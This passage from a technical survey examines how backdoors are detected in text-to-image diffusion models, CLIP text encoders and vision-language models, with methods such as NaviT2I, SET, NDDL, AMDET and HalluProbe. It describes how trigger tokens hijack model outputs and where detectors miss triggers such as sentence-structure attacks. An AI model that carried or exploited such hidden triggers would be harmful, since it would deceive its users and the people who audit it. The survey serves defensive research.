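In a prompt with six content words whose values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the 75th percentile is about 1.18, so the average covers only the four lowest values and equals 1.0. The score is 4.0, and it would be about 1.2 without the last word. Leaving out the top quarter keeps the trigger from raising the average it is compared with, but using the plain mean instead lowered the average AUROC by only 0.3 points.

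To set the threshold, the defender scores a set of benign prompts, computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and flags anything above $\mu+1.2\sigma$. Only this threshold is fitted to benign prompts; the rest of NaviT2I compares a word with its neighbours in the same prompt. If benign scores follow a bell curve, the rule wrongly flags about 11.5% of benign prompts.

Zhai's team tested NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with eight backdoors from five attacks. For each backdoor, they used 1,000 captions and put the trigger in half of them. NaviT2I's average AUROC was 96.3%, compared with 78.0% for T2IShield's covariance detector. It scored 99.8% on Rickrolling's style version and on a personalisation backdoor, neither of which replaces the whole image. Its lowest scores were 85.5% on EvilEdit and 89.7% on a version of BadT2I whose trigger is the sentence "I like this photo."

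Average accuracy was lower, at 89.3%, and much of the gap comes from the threshold. On Rickrolling's whole-prompt version, the AUROC was 99.9% but the accuracy was only 91.2%. Changing 1.2 to 1.5 in the threshold rule raised that accuracy to 93.5%, so many of the errors had been false alarms. The same change lowered accuracy on EvilEdit from 71.7% to 66.8%, because more of its triggers went undetected. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which setting is better. The threshold still worked on another set of photo captions and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where average accuracy was 88.3%. However, image captions resemble one another, so this is weak evidence about how well the threshold would work on the long lists of style words that people often type into image generators.

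Masking one token at a time often works on triggers of several words, because attackers usually want the backdoor to fire only when every part of the trigger is present, so removing one part switches it off. Triggers with no particular words are harder to detect. Zhai's team tried to plant a backdoor that responds to prompts in the style of the Bible, but it worked only 28.5% of the time and also fired on 16.3% of benign prompts, so they didn't count it as a successful attack. This left open whether NaviT2I could detect such triggers. Others later ran it on IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure, and measured an AUROC of 55%. Zhai's team also trained a version of BadT2I to keep the change in activations small. NaviT2I's AUROC stayed above 93% wherever that backdoor still worked reliably.

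The choice of layers matters for some attacks. In *NaviDet*, using only the layers in the first half of the denoiser lowered the AUROC on BadT2I from 97.0% to 75.9%, and using only the middle block lowered the AUROC on EvilEdit from 85.5% to 76.3%. Using all layers avoids guessing where the backdoor is. Since the method doesn't need cross-attention maps, it also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer with a different layout. There it scored 99.9% on Rickrolling's whole-prompt version and 82.8% on its style version.

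### The case for the first step

NaviT2I uses only the first step because the prompt has its greatest direct influence there. Zhai's team support this with a theorem. Let $\epsilon(x_t,t,c)$ be the noise that the model predicts for the noisy picture $x_t$ and prompt $c$. For any two prompts $c$ and $c'$,

$$\lVert\epsilon(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,t,c')\rVert_2\le O\!\left(\frac1\alpha\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)\right).$$

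Here $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise left in the picture, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number that keeps the probability of each picture strictly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. The exponential factor is 0.61 when $\sigma_t=1$ and about 0.000004 when $\sigma_t=0.2$. When little noise remains, only one training picture fits what is visible, so the model can predict the noise from the picture almost without using the prompt.

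The theorem assumes a perfectly trained model and a finite set of possible pictures. It gives only an upper limit, so it shows that the prompt can't matter much late in the process, but not that a trigger must stand out early. In experiments, predictions for different prompts became almost identical (a cosine similarity above 0.9999) after just eight steps. When Zhai's team switched between a triggered and a benign prompt partway through a 50-step generation, the final picture followed the earlier prompt, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps.

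Working at the first step also reduces computation. A prompt with $K$ content words needs $K+1$ passes through the denoiser. The captions in the main test had about six, so NaviT2I needed seven passes, which is 14% of a 50-step generation and 7% of a 100-step one. On one graphics card, it took 1.24 seconds per prompt, against 7.4 for T2IShield. Longer prompts need more passes, and with 30 content words, the 31 passes would be 62% of a 50-step generation.

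### Disturbing the attention layers

SET, published in April 2026, alters the model's attention instead of the prompt. Li and colleagues reasoned that more natural triggers leave fewer visible traces in normal operation, but that the model might still react differently when disturbed.

SET multiplies a cross-attention layer's scores, $S=QK^\top/\sqrt d$, by a factor $\lambda$ before softmax turns them into weights on the tokens' values $V$:

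$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V .$$

With $\lambda=1$ the layer works as usual. A factor below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a factor above 1 concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first normally gets 73% of the attention. With $\lambda=0.2$ it gets 55%, and with $\lambda=7$ it gets 99.9%.

SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 at each of the first five denoising steps. For each factor, step and selected layer, it records the mean squared difference between $R^\lambda$ and the normal output $R^1$, which gives 25 numbers per layer. Suppose the two tokens in the example have values of 1 and 0, so the normal output is 0.73. The factor 0.2 shifts the output by 0.18, which gives a squared difference of 0.033, and the factor 7 shifts it by 0.27, which gives 0.072. If both tokens had the same value, the output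 wouldn't change. The measurements depend both on how close the tokens' attention scores are and on how much their values differ, and a backdoor may alter either.

While measuring, SET also scales the denoiser's self-attention, which lets parts of the image influence one another. This helps the disturbance spread through the image, but SET records values only from the cross-attention layers.

The detector then learns what benign prompts look like on these measurements. It takes 1,000 of them, standardises the numbers and uses a small neural network to compress each prompt's list into a short vector $z_i$. It averages these vectors, discards the few that lie furthest from the average, and takes the average of the rest as a fixed centre $o$. Training then adjusts the network and a radius $R$ to minimise

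$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\!\left(0,\ \lVert z_i-o\rVert^2-R^2\right).$$

The first term favours a small sphere. The second adds a penalty for each of the $N$ benign prompts that falls outside it, and $\nu$ sets roughly what share of them can fall outside. At test time, SET flags any prompt whose vector lies outside the sphere.

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about why benign and triggered prompts should differ. Take one layer and one step, and let $\bar D(\lambda)$ be the average squared shift over a class of prompts. Close to $\lambda=1$,

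$$\bar D_{\text{benign}}(\lambda)\approx\Gamma_{\text{benign}}(\lambda-1)^2,\qquad \bar D_{\text{triggered}}(\lambda)\approx\Gamma_{\text{triggered}}(\lambda-1)^2 .$$

If the two coefficients $\Gamma$ differ, the two averages also differ for any factor close enough to 1. This result is correct, but it assumes that the two classes respond differently, which is what a detector needs to establish. It also applies only near 1, while SET multiplies scores by as much as 20. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the large factors as a practical way to amplify the difference. The averages can also differ even when most individual benign and triggered prompts overlap. The evidence for SET therefore has to come from its test results.

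SET had an average AUROC of 95.1% across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The next best method in the comparison, the graph-based version of Dynamic Attention Analysis, averaged 86.0%. SET scored over 99% on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, 92.9% on IBA and 83.4% on EvilEdit. The IBA score is still high for a trigger that can't be identified from any single word.

On those two attacks, though, accuracy was only 65.1% and 64.9%, in a test where flagging nothing would have scored about 50%. SET ranks most IBA prompts as more suspicious than most benign ones, but the radius it learns puts the boundary in the wrong place. A user would have only that radius for classifying prompts, and would misclassify about one in three on such a test. The EvilEdit score may even be too high, because the benign prompts were random captions while every triggered one was about a cat. A detector that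 merely identified prompts about cats would have scored well. Zhai's team avoided this problem by using captions about cats in both groups.

SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Li and colleagues changed one at a time and obtained these AUROC figures:

| Setting changed | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| None (default) | 95.1 |
| 600 benign prompts | 37.8 |
| 800 benign prompts | 61.8 |
| 1,200 benign prompts | 44.5 |
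| 1,500 benign prompts | 70.1 |
| No self-attention scaling | 33.8 |
| Only factors below 1 | 34.3 |
| Only factors above 1 | 77.6 |
| All layers | 64.7 |
| Denoising-step setting of 1 in place of the first five | 14.3 |

Li and colleagues suggest that too few benign prompts describe normal behaviour poorly, and that too many add variety and make the sphere too large. That could explain why detection is weaker with very few or very many prompts, but not why the score falls from 95.1% to 44.5% with 200 extra prompts and then rises to 70.1% with another 300. It also doesn't explain why several variants rank benign prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. BadActs made the same error on BadT2I. This reversal is consistent with the theorem, since a trigger may make the attention layers react either more or less strongly than usual.

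This weakens the main advantage of one-class modelling. SET trains without triggered prompts, but a defender would need them to find out that 1,000 benign prompts work and 1,200 don't. A defender facing an unknown backdoor would have to trust that the default settings suit that backdoor. SET's five-step runs may also save less time than expected, because one normal run and five disturbed ones would take about 30 denoising steps in total if the program runs them separately.

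### Predicting the next step

Li and colleagues, a different team, published Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL) in September 2026. They ran 1,000 benign prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the model's internal state changed by similar amounts at the same points in the process, whatever the subject. NDDL learns this normal pattern and flags prompts that deviate from it. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) uses a related idea, the consistency of the predicted noise over time.

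NDDL describes each denoising step with measurements from three places, which Li and colleagues call spaces:

- In the cross-attention space it records how widely attention spreads over the tokens, how many distinct patterns the map contains, what share of attention each token gets and how much the attention heads differ from one another.
- In the latent space, which holds the unfinished picture, it records the size of each channel, its mix of coarse and fine detail, how fast it is changing and how abruptly that change itself varies.
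- In the noise space, which holds the model's noise predictions, it records their size, spread, mix of coarse and fine detail and rate of change.

These numbers form a summary $r_t$ of step $t$. A small neural network, trained only on benign prompts run through the suspect model, predicts the next summary $\hat r_{t+1}$ from $r_t$ and the step number. At test time, NDDL measures the squared prediction error at each step, averages it over windows of five steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. Single steps gave weaker detection, and long windows diluted brief anomalies. The threshold again comes from the mean and standard deviation of benign scores.

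When does this guarantee that the two kinds of prompt get different scores? Suppose $F_t$ is the true rule by which benign summaries change at step $t$, and the trained network $\hat F_t$ is never wrong about that rule by more than $\eta$. For a benign prompt, the next summary is $F_t(r_t)$, so

$$\text{benign error}=\lVert F_t(r_t)-\hat F_t(r_t)\rVert\le\eta .$$

Now suppose that a trigger adds a push $\delta_t$ of size $\delta$ to this step. With $r_t^b$ as the summary of the triggered prompt,

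$$\text{triggered error}=\lVert \delta_t+F_t(r_t^b)-\hat F_t(r_t^b)\rVert\ge\delta-\eta .$$

The lower limit holds because the network's own error can cancel at most $\eta$ of the push. Every triggered error is larger than every benign one if $\delta-\eta>\eta$, or $\delta>2\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.3$, benign errors are at most 0.1 and triggered errors are at least 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. With $\delta=0.15$, a triggered error could be as low as 0.05, so the two ranges may overlap.

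The claim that the network is just as accurate on triggered prompts is weak, because the network has never seen any and a trigger may take the model into states that no benign prompt reaches. If the network's error in those states can be as large as 0.25, the guaranteed minimum for a push of 0.3 drops to 0.05, which is too low to guarantee detection. In practice, poor predictions in unfamiliar states may raise the error and help detection, but they would also cause false alarms on unusual benign prompts. Another reason $\eta$ may not be small is that the summary $r_t$ leaves out most of what the model is doing, so two benign prompts with the same $r_t$ can develop differently, and no predictor can be right about both.

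Li and colleagues tested NDDL against five attacks, running 1,000 benign and 1,000 triggered prompts for each, drawn from a collection of real user prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99%, and was 98.5% on EvilEdit. It was lowest on STEBA, a recent attack on which the best rival detector reached 89.3%. Results on the larger Stable Diffusion XL were similar. The tests did not include IBA, so they don't measure how well NDDL detects a sentence structure used as a trigger.

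Most of NDDL's performance comes from combining the three spaces. On BadT2I, Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of each combination:

| Measurements used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 63.5 |
| Latent only | 59.5 |
| Noise only | 58.7 |
| Latent and noise | 73.6 |
| Attention and noise | 84.5 |
| Attention and latent | 89.8 |
| All three | 99.0 |

This jump is larger than combining three weak, independent clues would produce. If each space gave independent, normally distributed evidence of the strength shown here, the best combination would be right about 68% of the time. The extra accuracy probably comes from relations between the spaces, which a network that sees all three can learn. For example, an attention pattern may normally lead to a particular change in the picture, and a trigger might break that link while the pattern and the change each still look ordinary.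 Li and colleagues say that the spaces complement one another but did not test this explanation directly.

NDDL was less accurate on transformer-based models than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its accuracy in detecting Rickrolling fell from 98.2% on version 1.5 to 91.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and it reached 92.3% on PixArt-α. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no separate cross-attention layers, so NDDL has to take its attention measurements from layers that handle text and images together, which may account for part of the drop.

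NDDL can also identify the trigger in a flagged prompt. It replaces each word with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "with", and checks how far the score falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it recovered the exact trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and in 89.2% of those with a trigger sentence. The search is slow because every replacement needs another partial generation, so a ten-word prompt with nine substitute words would need 90 of them.

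### Why the best steps differ

The three detectors work best at different denoising steps. NaviT2I works best at the first step and gets steadily worse at later ones. SET works best over the first five. For NDDL, Li and colleagues divided the 50 steps into three stages. The middle stage, steps 16 to 30, worked best, followed by the late stage and then steps 1 to 15.

The choice of attack doesn't explain this, because NDDL's comparison of stages used BadT2I, and NaviT2I detects BadT2I's one-token trigger with an AUROC of 97% from the first step alone. The trigger therefore leaves a trace at the start that NDDL's measurements don't detect.

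A better explanation is that the methods measure different things. NaviT2I compares the runs of two prompts from identical noise, so at the first step any difference in activations comes directly from the text. Later, the two runs are working on different pictures, and because masking a harmless word also changes the picture, the trigger is harder to single out. SET disturbs the link between text and picture, so it too works best while the text is shaping the picture. It seems to need several steps because measurements from the first few vary more between attacks.

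NDDL doesn't compare prompts or disturb anything. It watches how the picture develops, and in the early steps the picture is still mostly noise whether or not the prompt contains a trigger. Li and colleagues think that the trigger's effects have not yet become visible at that stage, and that in the late steps benign prompts vary so much that they hide the difference. They also show how an early push can carry over. If $e_t$ is the distance between the triggered and benign summaries, and the normal rule stretches such distances by at most a factor $L_t$ at step $t$, then

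$$e_{t+1}\le L_t\,e_t+\delta .$$

With $L_t=1.1$ and a push of 0.1 at every step, the upper bound on the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.21 and then to 0.33. With $L_t=0.5$, it never exceeds 0.2. Because the formula gives only an upper bound, deviations can build up but may not.

This does not contradict the theorem behind NaviT2I, which compares two prompts on the same noisy picture and does not cover how far their pictures have already drifted apart. A trigger can act mainly in the first few steps and still have its clearest visible effect in the middle ones. The timing matters for an image service because NaviT2I can reject a prompt before generation starts, whereas NDDL at its best setting must first let 30 of the 50 steps run.

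## Checking a model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The detectors described so far judge one prompt at a time, so a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. A person who has just downloaded a model may want to check it for one before then. They can run the model on any input, but they have no triggered prompt to study and don't know the target, or whether there is one.

Ordinary prompts don't set off the backdoor, so most audits use trigger inversion, which means trying to reconstruct the trigger. The auditor searches for a change to the input that makes the model behave as if a backdoor had been triggered, then judges whether a clean model would react as strongly.

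### Inverting a patch on an image

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, checks image classifiers for backdoors without knowing the trigger. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any image. An ordinary label needs a patch that covers much of the picture, but the attacker's label needs only a small one because the classifier has already learned to give that label when a small trigger is present.

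An encoder such as CLIP's has no class labels to scan. An auditor could train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that, but Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) show in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that this is unreliable. They planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse found it in a digit classifier built on the encoder, with an anomaly score of 2.18 against a threshold of 2. Classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects, built on the same encoder, scored only 1.49 and 1.23, because neither had a label for the digit. The auditor would therefore have to guess the target in order to choose a classifier with a matching label.

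Their own method, DECREE, looks for a crowded spot in the embedding space. In a clean encoder, random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, and stamping the trigger on all of them raised it to only 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99, because it moved every image to the target's embedding. DECREE searches for the smallest patch with this effect, whatever the target is. The patch has a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, whose entries run from 0 (keep the pixel) to 1 (replace it):

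$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t,\qquad \min_{m,t}\lVert m\rVert_1\ \text{ such that }\ \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)>0.99 .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $E$ is the encoder, $N$ is the number of images in a batch, and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ adds up the mask's entries to give the size of the patch. DECREE flags the encoder if that size is below 10% of the maximum.

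Feng and colleagues tested the method on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It wrongly flagged two clean encoders and missed three backdoored ones. All three misses were backdoors whose target was a set of captions about the word "one". Several captions make a less compact target than a single image, so the embeddings of triggered images are less tightly packed. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

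DECREE assumes the trigger is a fixed patch, and Feng and colleagues found that it may miss triggers spread over the whole image. *InverTune* (2025) also reconstructs image triggers in CLIP, but uses both the image and text encoders. It first identifies a likely target text, then searches for a trigger that moves image embeddings towards that text's embedding while leaving the images looking much the same.

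The triggers of early diffusion-model backdoors also suit this kind of search, because they are patterns added to the starting noise. *Elijah* (2023) recovers the pattern from the shift it causes in the model's predictions, generates pictures with it, and classifies the model as clean or backdoored by how uniform and smooth those pictures are. It was close to 100% accurate on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) measures the shift at several denoising steps, and *TERD* (2024) adapts trigger inversion to related kinds of generative model.

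### Searching for a trigger made of words

Inversion works on pixels and noise because they are continuous. The search can change a value slightly, check whether the result improves and continue in that direction. It can't adjust the tokens in a prompt this way because the vocabulary has no intermediate values between them.

Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^k$ triggers of $k$ tokens. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so there are about 2.4 billion two-token triggers and $10^{14}$ three-token triggers. At a million triggers per second, testing the three-token triggers alone would take almost four years, and the auditor doesn't know how long the trigger is.

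*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by searching over the vectors that a text encoder looks up for its tokens. Everything after that lookup works on the vectors. The paper's method, AMDET, inserts an extra vector after the beginning marker and adjusts it by gradient descent, as DECREE adjusts pixels. The vector need not correspond to any token. It only has to reproduce the trigger's effect, so a single vector can stand in for a phrase of fifteen tokens. The search doesn't reveal the trigger's words, but if it succeeds, it recovers an approximation of the target.

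### What a trigger does inside the text encoder

AMDET needs to know what effect to look for. The same team had already seen a trigger make the other words' cross-attention maps resemble its own when they built T2IShield. They now found a similar effect inside the text encoder and called it feature assimilation: the output embeddings of all the tokens in a triggered prompt become nearly alike. For a prompt with $N$ token embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_N$, they measure

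$$\mathrm{Sim}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j).$$

Three identical embeddings score 1, and three at right angles to one another score 1/3 because the sum includes each embedding's similarity to itself. Across 375 triggered prompts on each of three encoders, the score was typically around 0.8, clearly higher than for 375 benign prompts.

The cause appears to be self-attention, through which each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. Most of the attention in a benign prompt goes to the beginning marker, but in "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger, most of it goes to the trigger. Wang and colleagues found that, as they planted a backdoor, attention moved to the trigger at almost the same pace as the embeddings became alike.

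Benign prompts also concentrate their attention on one token, the beginning marker, so concentrated attention can't be the whole explanation. The difference is in the value vector of the favoured token, which determines what it passes on to the others. Wang and colleagues assume that the beginning marker has a short value vector. Suppose the marker receives 95% of the attention, but its value vector has length 0.05, while a word's has length 1. It then contributes about 0.05 to each token's output, no more than the words that share the other 5%. A trigger with the same attention and a value vector of length 1 would contribute 0.95, and every token would end up with almost the same output.

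They turn this into a proof. If $\epsilon$ is the ratio of the remaining attention to the attention on the favoured token, the similarity is below 1 by an amount of order $\epsilon$ for benign prompts and $\epsilon^2$ for triggered ones. With $\epsilon=0.05$, and ignoring constants, the similarities are about 0.95 and 0.998. The proof correctly predicts higher similarity for triggered prompts, but it puts both kinds of prompt close to 1, so it doesn't explain the 0.8 they measured or the wide gap between the two groups.

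### The search

AMDET needs a set of ordinary prompts, and Wang and colleagues use 4,000 from a public collection. Let $P$ be one of these prompts, $P\oplus v$ the same prompt with the vector $v$ inserted, $f$ the suspect encoder and $f_{\text{anchor}}$ a clean reference model, which Wang and colleagues call the anchor. AMDET looks for the $v$ that minimises, over all the prompts,

$$\mathcal L(v)=-\,\mathrm{Sim}(P\oplus v)+\lambda\cos\!\big(f(P),f(P\oplus v)\big)+\gamma\cos\!\big(f(P\oplus v),f_{\text{anchor}}(P\oplus v)\big).$$

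The first term rewards a vector that makes the token embeddings alike. The second rewards a vector that moves the prompt's embedding away from its original meaning. The third rewards a vector to which the suspect encoder and the anchor respond differently, as expected if one of them has a backdoor. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ balance the terms. Wang and colleagues give both weights as 0.1 when describing the method but as 1 when describing the experiments.

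AMDET is presented as needing no prior knowledge, but its anchor is a substantial requirement. The anchor is the official CLIP model or an earlier version from the same family, and the auditor has to assume that it is clean. Without the anchor term, AMDET detected none of the backdoored models. Removing the assimilation term lowered F1 from 85.1% to 55.8%, and removing the deviation term lowered it to 71.6%, because AMDET then flagged many clean models.

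### Backdoors that nobody planted

Wang and colleagues also ran the search on OpenAI's CLIP text encoder, which nobody had tampered with, and still found a vector that overrode the rest of the prompt. When they loaded the vector into an image generator as if it were a word, prompts on different subjects produced nearly the same picture. They call the vector a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, small changes that mislead an image classifier on almost any picture.

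An auditor who finds an input vector that produces extreme outputs can't treat it as proof of tampering. A large encoder accepts far more vectors than its vocabulary contains, and some of them produce extreme outputs although no one trained the model to respond to them. Such a vector may not match any text a user could type, in which case it is no danger to someone who only writes prompts. But a test that checks only whether the search found such a vector would still raise a false alarm.

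AMDET tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones by the shape of the loss around the vector it has found. It moves the vector by various amounts along two perpendicular directions and records the loss at each point, which gives a surface over a grid. The surface is usually a smooth, symmetric bowl around a planted backdoor, whereas it is irregular around a natural one.

To put a number on this, AMDET computes the two principal curvatures at each point inside the grid, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). At the bottom of a bowl such as $x^2+y^2$, both are positive. On a saddle such as $x^2-y^2$, one is positive and the other negative. AMDET then takes the share of all these values that are positive. It reports a backdoor if three conditions hold on a separate set of test prompts:

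- The similarity of the token embeddings exceeds 0.8 for at least 99% of the prompts.
- The inserted vector gives at least 95% of the prompts an embedding with a negative cosine to the original one.
- At least 80% of the curvatures are positive.

Wang and colleagues reason that the bowl arises because backdoor training made the trigger a local optimum, whereas the vector in a clean model was found only after training. This is not fully convincing, because AMDET finds its vector by the same minimisation in both kinds of model, so both vectors should lie near the bottom of a bowl. The curvature test still helps in practice. On CLIP, lowering the required share from 80% to 60% reduced precision from 75.7% to 63.4%, as more clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored. Raising it to 90% increased precision to 78.4% but reduced recall from 97.3% to 90.1%.

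### How often AMDET is right

The main test covered 3,600 encoders, half of them backdoored. They came from three families: CLIP; LongCLIP, which accepts longer prompts; and SigLIP, which uses a different training objective. Triggers were one to fifteen tokens long, and the target was either a text embedding or an image embedding. The clean encoders were fine-tuned on ordinary captions.

| Encoder | Target | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
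|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 87.3 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| CLIP | Image | 87.7 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| LongCLIP | Text | 88.3 | 98.0 | 92.9 |
| LongCLIP | Image | 87.9 | 94.7 | 91.1 |
| SigLIP | Text | 100.0 | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| SigLIP | Image | 100.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 |

AMDET's average F1 was 89.9%, and checking one model took about five and a half minutes on a single consumer graphics card. F1 was similar across the encoders, but the types of error differed. On SigLIP, AMDET raised no false alarms and missed about one backdoor in five. On CLIP and LongCLIP, it missed fewer backdoors but wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean models. If one in a hundred downloaded CLIP encoders had a backdoor, AMDET would raise about 14 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

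The false-alarm rate may also depend on how the clean models were fine-tuned. All the clean models in this experiment were fine-tuned on photo captions. Teaching an encoder a new word for a character or style makes it respond to that word differently from the original CLIP, which is what the anchor term rewards. The word would cause a false alarm only if it also overrode the rest of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

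On CLIP and LongCLIP, the vector AMDET recovered produced an embedding close to the real trigger's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.88. On SigLIP, the similarity was only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's training spreads its embeddings out more, which makes the target harder to reach.

AMDET's recall on CLIP stayed above 90% for every trigger length, and above 92% whether the 4,000 prompts came from users of image generators, photo captions or ChatGPT. Recall was around 80% when one model had up to five triggers. Wang and colleagues also trained backdoors with a penalty on feature assimilation. With the strongest penalty they tried, the attack worked 97.5% of the time and AMDET still detected about 97% of the models, so it seems hard to train this kind of backdoor without feature assimilation.

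However, Wang and colleagues consider only universal backdoors triggered by the same tokens every time. This excludes IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure, and Rickrolling's style version. In the style version, a prompt about a cat still yields a cat, so the backdoor doesn't require the prompt's token embeddings to become alike. AMDET inspects only the text encoder, so it would also miss EvilEdit, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I.

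### Looking for the target in clean images

A generative vision-language model answers in words, and a backdoor's target may be one of them, so an auditor can also look for the target word. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this without trying to reconstruct a trigger. It shows the model ordinary images and checks whether the model is unusually likely to produce one particular word.

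Suppose an attacker has trained a model to call a person a dog whenever an image contains the trigger. Guo and colleagues found that this training also makes the model more inclined to write "dog" in general. Given a clear image, the model still describes what is there. The inclination shows when the image is too poor to help much and the model relies on its language habits, which is also when vision-language models hallucinate, or describe things that aren't in the image. The backdoor can therefore affect the model's output even without the trigger, which also matters for trigger-free semantic corruption.

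HalluProbe brings this out by adding heavy noise to each image, until a person can make out little more than outlines. At every step of the answer it compares the model's logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token, for the noisy image $I'$ and the clean image $I$:

$$\ell_{\text{more}}(y)=(1+\lambda)\,\ell(y\mid I')-\lambda\,\ell(y\mid I).$$

Suppose the strength $\lambda$ is 1, and "skier" has a logit of 8 for the clean image and 4 for the noisy one, while "dog" has 2 and 5. The combined scores are 0 for "skier" and 8 for "dog", so the model writes "dog". Swapping the two images in the formula gives visual contrastive decoding, an existing technique for reducing hallucinations. The scores are then 12 for "skier" and −1 for "dog". Given a photograph of a ski jump, one backdoored model described the skier normally under visual contrastive decoding, but under the original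 formula it described a dog in a blue jacket, skiing in mid-air.

Some words in the first answer still come from the picture, so HalluProbe keeps only those that don't appear in the second. It pools them over 100 images and computes how large a share of the pool each word has. The model's score is the gap between the two most frequent words:

$$S=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)} .$$

If the pool holds 1,000 words, and "dog" appears 45 times and "table" 15 times, the gap is 0.045 − 0.015 = 0.03. This is above the threshold of 0.023, so HalluProbe reports a backdoor. A clean model also hallucinates, but its hallucinations vary from image to image, and no single word appears far more often than the rest.

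Guo and colleagues tested HalluProbe on three models of about eight billion parameters, InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, using six attacks, including BadNets and VLOOD. Each of the eighteen combinations of model and attack had 24 backdoored and 24 clean copies. HalluProbe's accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 97.9% and averaged 93.4%. On each model, it wrongly flagged one or two of the 24 clean copies. It did worst on an attack whose trigger is a colour shift across the whole image, missing three to five of the 24 backdoored copies on each model.

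That colour attack shows why it helps not to have to find the trigger. Neural Cleanse, adapted to these models, searches for a patch. It reached about 90% accuracy on BadNets, which uses that kind of trigger, but only 50% to 56% on the colour attack, about the same as guessing. HalluProbe's score depends on the target word, so the form of the trigger matters less.

Guo and colleagues tested only targets that are single words for common objects. In the main tests, every attack replaced "person" with "dog". Accuracy stayed in about the same range with five other pairs, such as "car" and "truck", and when they planted three targets in one model, one of the three still stood out. But an attacker might want a refusal, a whole sentence or compliance with harmful requests, and a count of individual words may not reveal those. Guo and colleagues also did not test attacks that keep the original labels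 on the poisoned training images, which they expect to leave a weaker trace.

HalluProbe could raise false alarms on specialised models. A model fine-tuned on chest X-rays might well mention lungs when describing every noisy image, even without a backdoor. The clean copies in the test had the same fine-tuning set-up as the backdoored ones, so the test doesn't show whether HalluProbe would wrongly flag a clean model with a narrow subject.

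Like T2IShield's labelled prompts, the threshold depends on having known backdoored examples. Guo and colleagues set it using copies of LLaVA-NeXT that they had backdoored with BadNets, then kept it for everything else. It seems to carry over well, since the best threshold for each combination lay between 0.018 and 0.027, and setting it on a different attack changed accuracy on LLaVA-NeXT by at most about four points. An auditor with another model would still want a known backdoored copy to check the value against.

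HalluProbe needs far less internal access than AMDET because it reads the output logits and not the hidden layers, although the auditor has to control how the model picks each word. It is slower, taking about 19 seconds per image on LLaVA-NeXT, or 32 minutes for the full set. Shortening the answers saves time but lowers the detection rate. With BadNets on Qwen3-VL, cutting the limit from 64 tokens to 16 reduced the share of backdoored copies it caught from 100% to 50%, because many answers ended before the target word appeared.

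### Patterns in the weights

Planting a backdoor by training changes the weights, so an auditor might also look for traces of that training. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, report two such patterns in text-to-image diffusion models. The first, called enrichment, is an abnormal build-up of gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training. A likely reason is that an attacker trains the same association over and over, which repeatedly updates the same part of the network. The second is that only a limited subset of the denoising steps is critical to planting the backdoor.

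Pan and colleagues' detector, STEDF, models enrichment in the weights together with anisotropy across the denoising steps. A set of numbers is anisotropic when it varies much more in some directions than in others. They report a best-case detection rate of 99.8%.

STEDF did less well in later tests by Li and colleagues, who compared it and other detectors with NDDL. STEDF's accuracy was at most 89.3%, even on STEBA, an attack from the *STEDiff* paper itself. Those tests used STEDF to judge prompts, so they don't show how well it would work for auditing a model when no one has a triggered prompt.

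Results from language models suggest some caution about looking for backdoors in weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for trigger tokens in the weights of fine-tuned language models, because such tokens attract attention, as they do in AMDET's text encoders. It cites an earlier detector that used only weights. That detector's AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion, and its thresholds did not carry over from one model to another. TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on small models for which the auditor has reference models to compare.

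## Detecting triggered images and poisoned training data in vision-language models

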